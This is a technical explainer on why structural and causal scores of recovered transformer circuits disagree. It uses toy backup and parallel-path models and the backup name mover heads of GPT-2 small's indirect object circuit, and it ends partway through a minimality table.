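# Redundancy, backup heads and self-repair: why structural and causal scores of a recovered circuit disagree

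## Circuits, reference circuits and the two kinds of score

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down the procedure it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that procedure from the trained network. Much of the work is finding *circuits*, small parts of a network that, according to the researcher, carry out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

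Researchers can check a proposed circuit in two ways. A structural score compares its parts with those of a reference circuit, which is treated as correct. A causal score measures whether the circuit still produces the behaviour when other parts of the network are switched off. The two scores often disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from redundancy. Trained networks contain spare and parallel routes to the same answer, and some of the spare routes do almost nothing until another part stops working.

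### A transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the *residual stream*, and it is updated layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. An *unembedding* matrix then turns the final vector into a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

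Every component adds to the same stream, so a later component receives the sum of what the earlier ones added. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with the components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which circuit researchers have done most of their work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in this model, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head separately.

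A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Some researchers specify only its nodes, while others also specify its edges. This matters because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits both ways in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. When they kept every outgoing edge of the chosen nodes instead of only the chosen edges, apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points.

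### The indirect object task

Most of the evidence on backup behaviour comes from one small task. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

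Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because logits are logarithmic, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, including one class that takes on its role only when the main heads are disabled.

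### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

To find out what a component does, researchers *ablate* it, meaning that they replace its output with another value as the model runs and let the rest of the computation proceed. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. One way such procedures can differ is in the replacement value.

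*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is easy to do, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead used *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of prompts. Their prompts used the same template with three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name belongs in a given place, but not which name or that one of them is repeated. *Resample ablation*, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, uses the component's output on another prompt, such as the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Sally". Its advantage is that the component produces the replacement value in ordinary use.

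Mean and resample ablation both delete what varies between prompts and leave what stays constant. The choice of prompts that supply the replacement activations therefore largely determines what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues conclude that a published score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of an ablation, using definitions from causal inference. The *total effect* is the change in the output score when one ablates a component and every later component recomputes from the altered stream. The *direct effect* is the change when one ablates the component but holds all the others at the values they had in the intact model. Because the final stream is a sum, one can estimate the direct effect without an ablation by passing the component's own output through the unembedding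 matrix, with the final normalisation factor held fixed, and measuring how much it adds to the score.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. Removing it has a direct effect of −2.0, but if its absence causes a later head to raise its own contribution from 0.2 to 1.4, the total effect is only −0.8. This compensation is called self-repair. The total effect can also be larger in magnitude than the direct effect, when later components depend on the ablated component's output. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller in most layers of the 7-billion-parameter model they studied, although they had expected it to be larger.

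### Where reference circuits come from

The reference circuit is usually one that people have worked out by hand. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and inspecting what the heads attend to at each step. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, later used the IOI circuit, among others, to grade their algorithm ACDC. ACDC goes through the model's graph and prunes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. They rightly call this grading imperfect, because nobody knows the true circuit of GPT-2 small and a human analysis can leave things out.

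The alternative is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program, such as one that reverses a sequence, into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit follows from the program. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models look little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers that learn by gradient descent, as ordinary models do, but under a constraint that forces a known circuit on them. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

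To enforce the constraint, the training procedure runs the known circuit and the new transformer side by side, replaces corresponding activations in the two with their values on another input, and penalises the transformer if the outputs then differ. It also swaps activations in components outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct output. This leaves little room for redundancy, because a spare component that restored the original answer after a swap inside the circuit would make the transformer's output differ from the known circuit's and raise the penalty. GPT-2 small was trained without such a penalty, which is a reason to expect the structural and causal scores to agree better on purpose-built models than on naturally trained ones.

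Researchers still use both kinds of reference circuit. For example, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four published circuits, including the 963-edge IOI circuit, and ten from InterpBench.

### Structural scores

Take a model with six components, in which the reference circuit consists of components 1, 2, 3 and 4. A discovery method gives each component an importance score, here in descending order:

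| Component | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| In the reference circuit | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the method returns components 1, 2 and 5. *Precision* is the share of recovered components that belong to the reference, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of the reference that the method recovered, here 2 out of 4, or 0.5. *Intersection-over-union* (the Jaccard index) divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one, here 2 out of 5, or 0.4.

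These all depend on the cutoff. *ROC-AUC* removes that dependence by covering every cutoff. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate (recall) against the false-positive rate (the share of components outside the reference that the method includes) as the cutoff moves from the top of the list to the bottom. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen reference component ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. The example has 4 × 2 = 8 such pairs. Components 3 and 4 both rank below component 5, and the other six pairs are in the right order, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5.

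Conmy and colleagues compute this over edges. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) computes it over nodes, using circuits from human analysis as the reference.

None of these calculations requires running the model. A missing component lowers the score by the same amount whether removing it destroys the behaviour or leaves it unchanged. The method in the contextual decomposition paper has a high ROC-AUC partly because it finds the backup and negative heads of the IOI circuit, which rival methods struggle to find. A backup head adds little to the intact model's answer, but it counts as much in the score as a head that contributes far more.

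### Causal scores

Running a circuit C means running the whole model M on the task with everything outside C ablated. F(C) is the average logit difference this produces, and F(M) is that of the intact model. Wang and colleagues measure *faithfulness* by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. For their circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the F(M) of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

A gap of 0.46 tells one little about a task with a different scale, and later authors normalise it. With ∅ for the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated, the formula becomes

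faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this version in *MIB*, their benchmark of interpretability methods. Hanna and colleagues use the same ratio, with the model's score on corrupted prompts as the baseline. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the intact model. If F(M) is 3.5, F(∅) is 0.5 and F(C) is 2.9, the faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8.

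The ratio can exceed 1. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model. Mueller and colleagues think the purpose determines whether such a circuit is better or worse, and they report two numbers, both taken over a range of circuit sizes. One is higher for circuits that perform better, and the other measures the distance from 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses |1 − faithfulness| and calls it unfaithfulness. Others, including Conmy and colleagues, compare the full output distributions of circuit and model instead of contrasting two answers. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

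A faithful circuit can still omit much of what the model has in reserve. Wang and colleagues therefore ask whether circuit and model stay alike when both suffer the same damage. Choose a set K of components from the circuit, ablate it in both, and compute the *incompleteness score*

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where the backslash means "without". The circuit is *complete* if this number is small for every K. When it is large because the damaged model still performs well, something outside the circuit is filling in for K. The difficulty is the word "every": 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled instead, with random sets, with whole classes of heads, and with a greedy search for the sets that make the score as bad as possible.

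*Minimality* concerns the opposite fault, a circuit that carries passengers. For each component v there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The set K is there because a component with a working substitute makes no visible difference until the substitute has gone too. The running text of the IOI paper misprints this formula, with F(C \ {v}) as the first term; the caption to its plot of minimality scores has it right. Anyone who implements the misprint will get wrong answers in just the cases that matter here. Suppose a circuit consists of two parallel halves, either of which is enough for the task. Let v be an essential component of one half and K the whole of the other. Then C \ {v} and C \ K both still work, and the misprinted score is close to zero. The correct formula compares one half with the same half minus v, and the difference is large. By the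 correct formula, every component of the IOI circuit shifts the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is *sufficient* for a behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. To test whether the circuit is *necessary*, they ablate the circuit itself, leave the rest of the model alone, and check whether the behaviour disappears. The same contrast exists for single components, where researchers either restore a clean activation in a corrupted run (sufficiency) or corrupt an activation in a clean run (necessity). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two tests are not symmetric, and redundancy is an obvious case in which they give different results. If the model has a second route to the answer, a circuit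 that covers only the first can be sufficient without being necessary.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned both questions into strict statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. For sufficiency, the circuit and the intact model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. For necessity, the model's performance without the circuit should be statistically independent of the intact model's performance. They also tested for superfluous edges. The two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests, and the IOI circuit failed all three. Still, knocking out the IOI circuit hurt performance more than knocking out random circuits of the same size. So the published circuit matters to the task, but task-relevant information remains outside it.

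### How the scores come apart

A circuit can be faithful while it lacks much of the reference. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version of their IOI circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It keeps 13 of the 26 heads, so its recall against the full circuit is one half, yet it scores better on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1 compared with the full circuit's 0.46. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under assumptions of local linearity and a finite decision margin, that a single task can have several faithful circuits that barely overlap.

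A circuit can also match the reference well but perform poorly on its own. Hanna and colleagues compared two versions of edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of edges. Circuits from both versions had high node overlap with reference circuits, but those from the older version were less faithful on many of the tasks. Hanna and colleagues concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

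## A worked example: backup, parallel and jointly necessary paths

A model with two components is enough to make the scores disagree, and it is small enough to check by hand. Call the components a and b, and let the output be the logit difference. Component a adds 3.0 to it. Component b sits in a later layer and reads what a has written. If a has written the answer, b adds nothing; if a is missing, b adds 2.4. Ablating a component sets its contribution to zero, so there are four possible runs:

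| Components left working | a and b | a alone | b alone | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0 |

Ablating a lowers the output from 3.0 to 2.4, a drop of 0.6. Ablating b alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both lowers it by 3.0, so b makes up for 80% of the loss when only a is ablated. The two separate drops add up to 0.6, a fifth of the joint drop. A researcher who ablates one component at a time therefore misses the other 2.4.

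By the previous section's definitions, the total effect of ablating a is −0.6. The direct effect, with b held at its intact value of zero, is −3.0. Both effects are zero when b is ablated instead.

### Scoring the backup pair

Suppose the reference circuit is {a, b}. The possible circuits then score as follows, where the last column gives the worst incompleteness over all choices of the ablated set K:

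| Circuit | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Worst incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| {b} | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| {a, b} | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Circuit {a} produces 3.0 on its own, the same as the intact model, so its faithfulness is 1.0 even though half the reference is missing. Removing K = {a} from both the circuit and the model exposes the gap. The circuit is then empty and produces 0, while the model still has b and produces 2.4, so the incompleteness is |0 − 2.4| = 2.4.

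Circuit {b} has a faithfulness of 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, not far below the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit, even though b contributes nothing when the model runs normally. Testing {b} requires ablating everything outside it, including a, and ablating a switches b on. The score therefore supports the claim that b *can* do most of the task, but it is no evidence that b does any of it in the intact model.

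The structural scores have a weakness too, because they depend on whether we include backups in the reference. If we included only components that are active in the intact model, the reference would be {a}. Circuit {b} would then have a precision and recall of 0, while its faithfulness would still be 0.8. Circuit {a, b} would drop to a precision of 0.5, even though it is the only one of the three circuits that matches the model under every ablation.

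Redundancy also distorts rankings. Suppose we add ten components that do nothing, keep {a, b} as the reference, and rank all twelve by how much performance drops when each one is ablated. Component a comes first with a drop of 0.6, while b ties with the ten idle components at zero, so nothing in the ranking separates b from them. ROC-AUC compares each reference component with each idle one, which gives 20 pairs. The 10 pairs with a are in the right order and the 10 with b are ties, which count half, so the score is 15/20 = 0.75.

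### A full backup and two parallel paths

If b adds 3.0 when a is missing, instead of 2.4, the four runs give 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 0. Ablating either component alone does not change the result, but ablating both reduces it to 0. Circuits {a} and {b} each have a recall of 0.5, a faithfulness of 1.0 and a worst incompleteness of 3.0.

Two quite different models produce these numbers. In the backup model, b is idle until a disappears. In the parallel model, a and b both contribute 3.0 on every run, but the output levels off at 3.0, say because a later component that reads both of them has reached its maximum. The output is then the smaller of 3.0 and a + b. With both components working, the sum is 3.0 + 0 in the backup model and 3.0 + 3.0 in the parallel one, and the output is 3.0 either way. (This is the kind of case with which Wang and colleagues motivate their completeness criterion.)

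The four runs give identical results in both models, so no score computed from them, including faithfulness, completeness and minimality, can separate the two. The same is true when the compensation is only partial. If b contributed 2.4 on every run under the same ceiling, the results would be 3.0, 3.0, 2.4 and 0, just as for the original backup.

We can distinguish the backup model from the parallel one by using b's value in the intact run. The simplest way is to read off b's contribution, which is 0 in the backup model and 3.0 in the parallel one. Another is to freeze b at its intact value and then ablate a. The output of the backup model falls to 0, because b is stuck at zero and cannot compensate, while the output of the parallel model stays at 3.0. Showing that a produces the answer and b merely could requires this kind of evidence, which ordinary ablation cannot provide.

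### Parts that are all necessary

Suppose a circuit is a chain of ten steps, each using the previous step's result, that adds 3.0 to the output only if all ten work. A discovery method finds nine of the steps and nothing else. Its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.9, which are excellent by the standards of the field, but its faithfulness is 0. Structurally, the missing step is only a tenth of the circuit, but the behaviour depends on it entirely. Including extra components is harmless by comparison. A method that returns all ten steps and ninety idle components has a precision of 0.1 and a faithfulness of 1.0.

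Other causal tests can miss the fault. Ablating the nine recovered steps in the full model removes the behaviour, so the circuit passes a test of necessity. A circuit with only one of the ten steps would also pass, despite a recall of 0.1. The incompleteness score detects the fault only when K is empty, in which case it equals the faithfulness gap. If K contains any step of the chain, the circuit and the model both give 0, so the difference is 0.

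Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify such cases by how a component depends on the components that feed it. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one input is enough, and in an ADDER gate the contributions sum. In their analysis of gates that feed the output directly, a fully faithful circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate.

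The pattern reverses for completeness. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, which is a simpler definition than the one Wang and colleagues use. Under this definition, a complete circuit must include every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate. A researcher looking for the smallest faithful circuit therefore has a reason to discard redundant paths, since each extra path makes the circuit larger without improving its faithfulness score.

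### Parts that add, and parts that subtract

Suppose component c adds 2.0 to the output and d adds 1.0, and neither affects the other. Ablating c lowers the output by 2.0, ablating d lowers it by 1.0, and ablating both lowers it by 3.0, the sum of the separate effects. Circuits {c} and {d} both have a recall of 0.5, but their faithfulness is 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. If each component added 1.5, recall and faithfulness would be equal. The completeness test adds no information here, because the difference between the model and circuit {c} is always the 1.0 that d adds, whether K is empty or contains c.

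Faithfulness and recall stop agreeing when a component works against the right answer. Suppose n subtracts 1.0, so the intact model gives 2.0. A circuit of c and d without n gives 3.0, so its faithfulness is 3.0 / 2.0, or 150%, while its recall is 0.67.

A score of 150% looks odd, but the problem with circuit {c} is harder to notice. The circuit gives 2.0, like the intact model, because leaving out d loses 1.0 and leaving out n gains it back. Its faithfulness is therefore 100%, with a recall of only 0.33. It also passes the completeness test, since the omitted parts sum to zero whatever K is, and it is minimal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes the same problem in real transformer heads, where half the helpful components can look like a full recovery if all the harmful ones are left out, and calls it unsolved. KL divergence penalises the 150% circuit because it counts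 deviations in either direction, but it may not detect the problem with {c}, whose output is exactly right. Single ablations in the intact model do detect it, since removing d lowers the output by 1.0 and removing n raises it by 1.0.

### Noising and denoising

Single ablations fail on a and b, then, and succeed on c, d and n. The outcome also depends on where the experiment starts: *noising* corrupts one component in a clean run, and *denoising* restores one component in a corrupted run. In the toy models, the corrupted run is the run with everything ablated. The effects are:

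| Structure | Cost of noising one component | Gain from denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| Partial backup | a: 0.6, b: 0 | a: 3.0, b: 0 |
| Two parallel paths | 0 for each | 3.0 for each |
| Two inputs that a later component needs together | 3.0 for each | 0 for each |
| Additive pair | c: 2.0, d: 1.0 | c: 2.0, d: 1.0 |

With parallel paths, noising one leaves the other working, so the output does not change. Denoising starts with neither working, so restoring either one restores the output. When two inputs are both necessary, noising one breaks the behaviour, but restoring one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. For additive components, the measured effect is the same from either starting point.

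Chen and colleagues state this as a general result. Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. Most discovery methods use noising, so redundant paths are what they typically miss. (Chen and colleagues go on to combine the two directions in one algorithm.)

How much of an OR gate survives depends on the method. With a threshold of 1.0, ACDC's pruning rule keeps one component of the original backup pair, and the order of testing determines which. If the algorithm tests b first, it removes b because the output doesn't change. It then keeps a, because removing a as well would lower the output by 3.0. If it tests a first, it removes a because the output falls by only 0.6, then keeps b because removing b would lower the output by a further 2.4. In the second case, the algorithm returns the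 component that was inactive in the intact model and discards the one that produced the output.

Gradient-based methods estimate effects from the slope of the output at the intact run, without removing any components. In the parallel model, that slope is zero for both components because their sum of 6.0 is above the ceiling of 3.0. The recovered circuit therefore omits both paths. This fits the classification by Chen and colleagues, in which greedy search and learned masks recover part of an OR gate under noising and linear estimates recover none of it.

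*How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which is a fair description when b recomputes after a is lost. Denoising, however, copies b's value from the clean run, where it is zero because a is working, so the patch restores nothing. Denoising therefore finds both of two parallel paths but misses an idle backup. To see b's effect, one has to ablate a and let b recompute.

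Chains require similar caution, because a clean value copied into one step already includes the results of all earlier steps. The same guide describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses both words to produce the answer. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, since its clean value includes what the head supplied. But a circuit containing only that neuron would fail, because the head would be ablated. In a strict ten-step chain, copying in the clean value of *any* step would restore the output, though no step can do the task alone.

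### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have worried about these structures for decades. The best-known modern account is David Lewis's 1973 theory. Its guiding idea is that a cause makes a difference, so one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). An ablation applies the same test to a component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research has adopted this theory without paying enough attention to its known failures.

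In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken it, the shattering is *overdetermined*. Neither throw made a difference, since the other would have broken the bottle anyway, yet it seems absurd to say that neither was a cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw *preempts* Billy's. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

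Parallel paths correspond to overdetermination, and Mueller classes backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. The toy component b more closely resembles another case in the encyclopedia, in which two assassins take aim and one holds his fire when he sees the other shoot. Lewis handles this case by considering an intermediate event. Once the first bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held back, so the victim's death does depend on that bullet. The equivalent in a network is to remove a's contribution after b has read it. By then b can't compensate, so the output falls by the full 3.0, which is a's direct effect.

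*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) shows why the ablation results alone could not separate a backup from a parallel path. In a causal model that records only who threw a rock and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy have identical roles. Distinguishing preemption from simultaneous hits requires another variable whose value differs between the two cases, such as whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. In the toy models, that variable is b's contribution in the intact run. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies a later version of their definition of causation by keeping "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, "no", and removing Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Freezing b at zero before ablating a is the same procedure.

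Mueller concludes that methods that test one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. He expects their recall to be lower than researchers assume, and he points out that nobody knows which kinds of component are missing. He is slightly too optimistic about preemption, writing that a simple ablation would find the main component and that only the backup stays hidden until the main one is gone. This is true when b restores 2.4, because ablating a still causes a drop of 0.6. When b restores the full 3.0, ablating a causes no drop, and both components stay hidden. His description will mostly hold in practice, because the backups found so far tend to compensate only in part.

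Mueller considers two objections. The first is that losing some recall is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions towards those kinds. The second is that effects in networks are graded, so a redundant component should still show a small effect. But researchers usually apply a cutoff to decide what goes into the circuit, and a cutoff of 1.0 would exclude component a, which produces the entire answer.

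The argument is weaker on how often this happens. Mueller concedes that several causes of one effect in a network will often add up, like c and d, so ablation can find the effect of each. He also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though there were already examples of preemption.

Testing every combination of components would settle the matter, but the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small already form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of components, and activating idle components as well as silencing active ones. He also recommends more varied prompts, because components that look redundant on a narrow task may do different things. For example, if one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political ones, either might be enough to make a model name a country. Only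 prompts that contain one kind of term without the other would distinguish them.

For the toy models, with the full set of working components as the reference in each case, the disagreements are these:

| Structure | Circuit scored | Recall | Faithfulness | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial backup | main component only | 0.5 | 1.0 | the missing backup is idle in the intact model |
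| Partial backup | backup only | 0.5 | 0.8 | the test itself switches the backup on |
| Full backup or parallel paths | either component | 0.5 | 1.0 | each component is enough alone |
| Ten necessary steps | nine of the ten | 0.9 | 0 | one gap breaks the whole chain |
| Equal additive pair | either component | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Additive pair with an opposing component | both helpful components | 0.67 | 1.5 | nothing holds the answer down |
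| Additive pair with an opposing component | stronger helpful component | 0.33 | 1.0 | the two omissions cancel out |

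## Backup name mover heads in the indirect object circuit

The toy pair a and b has a real counterpart in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object task, three attention heads write the correct name into the output. When researchers ablate all three, other heads make up for most of the loss. Wang and colleagues came across this in 2022 while checking a circuit they thought was nearly finished.

### The seven classes of heads

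Wang and colleagues group the 26 heads by the role they play in completing the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero. The "S" in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | at the word after the first "John", record which word came before it |
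| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", use the Previous Token Heads' record to produce the same signal |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the last word, pick up the signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
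| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute little until the Name Movers are gone, then help write "Mary" |

Redundancy occurs throughout the circuit. Every class has at least two heads, and the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads produce the same result in different ways.

The S-Inhibition Heads' signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from prompts in which one or both parts pointed to the wrong name. Reversing the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, which put "John" ahead by almost as much as "Mary" had been. Position had a little over twice the effect of the name.

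### Path patching

Wang and colleagues first needed to find the heads that affect the output directly. Ordinary ablation can't isolate these, because removing a head also changes what every later head receives. They therefore introduced *path patching*, which changes a head's output along chosen paths only. For a head h and the logits it works like this:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and on a second prompt with three unrelated names in place of the original ones, and store the output of every head in both runs.
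2. Run the ordinary prompt again, but give h its output from the second prompt and freeze every other head at its output from the first. The MLPs recompute.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact model.

When the target is another head, step 2 gives the input that this head would have received. One more run inserts that input into the target head and recomputes everything after it. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The result is close to the direct effect defined earlier, except that the MLPs' outputs can change in response.

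Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and the more attention they put on a name, the more they raise its logit (correlation above 0.81).

To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the representation of a name by a head's output weights and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads scored 98% on the same test when the sign of their weights was reversed, compared with an average of 12%.

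Wang and colleagues found the rest of the circuit by repeating the search with new targets. They searched for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, which determine what a head looks for, and found the S-Inhibition Heads. Searching for heads that affect the S-Inhibition Heads' values led to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, and a search on the Induction Heads' keys led to the Previous Token Heads. A further search on the S-Inhibition Heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less clean attention patterns and which they call "fuzzy".

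Path patching is good at finding Name Movers because it freezes all the other heads, so no later head can compensate. Freezing them also gives a low score to any head that contributes little in the intact model, no matter how much that head would contribute after an ablation.

### Ablating all three Name Movers

Because every class of heads had several members, Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some. They ablated all three Name Movers at once, expecting to expose any that remained. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4, even though these three heads had the largest positive direct effects.

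They then repeated the path patching with the Name Movers still ablated. Heads that had previously had small positive effects were now the main contributors. The negative heads subtracted less than before, and 10.7 had even begun to help. (Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random; a later section takes up that hypothesis.)

Some of the heads that now contributed were S-Inhibition Heads, which were already in the circuit. From the others, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% and named them Backup Name Movers. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

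Before the ablation, only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble Name Movers in what they attend to and what they write. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit difference. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly writes "John", the wrong answer, so a researcher who inspected it in the intact model would have no reason to list it among the heads that produce "Mary".

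The published list of backup heads is probably also too short. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup heads without ablating anything. They collected heads that attend from the last word to the indirect object and whose weights copy names, then split them by how much each contributes in the intact model. The three largest contributors were the three published Name Movers. Of the five heads that contributed little, three were on the published list of backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were not. After an ablation, the five as a group made up for more of the loss than comparable heads from the same layers. A discovery method that returned 11.1 would lose precision against the published circuit, even though including that head may well be correct.

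### Completeness and minimality of the full circuit

With the backups included, the circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the intact model's 3.56. The circuit includes them for completeness, so that if one ablates the Name Movers in both the circuit and the model, the circuit also has heads that can take over.

Wang and colleagues found only small incompleteness scores when K was one of ten random sets or a whole class of heads. The greedy search, however, found sets whose removal from both the circuit and the model left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

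Wang and colleagues found these sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes. However, all four sets listed in the appendix contain at least one Previous Token Head and at least one Induction Head, while only one contains a Backup Name Mover. This suggests that some of the missing redundancy lies in the early part of the circuit, where the model detects the repeated name, though four sets are too few to establish this. The printed pseudocode for the search picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's output, rather than using the incompleteness score described in the text.

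The appendix also casts some doubt on the favourable results for whole classes. It lists a logit difference of 2.11 for the circuit without the three Name Movers, while removing the same heads from the model lowers its logit difference by 5%, to about 3.38. The incompleteness would then be nearly 1.3, which is hard to call small. However, the same table lists 2.62 for the full circuit, where the main text implies 3.10, so the table's values may come from a different run and are more safely compared with each other than with those in the text.

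Within the table, the minimality tests show how deep the reserves go. Here heads leave the circuit one after another, and each row keeps all the earlier ablations:

| Head ablated next | Logit difference of what remains |
|---|---|
| none | 2.62 |
| 9.9 (Name Mover) | 2.26 |
| 10.0 (Name Mover) | 1.91 |
| 9.6 (Name Mover) | 2.11 |
| 10.10 (backup) | 1.88 |
| 10.6 (backup) | 1.65 |
| 10.2 (backup) | 1.49 |
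| 10.1 (backup) | 1.37 |
| 11.2 (backup) | 0.95 |
| 9.7 (backup) | 0.81 |

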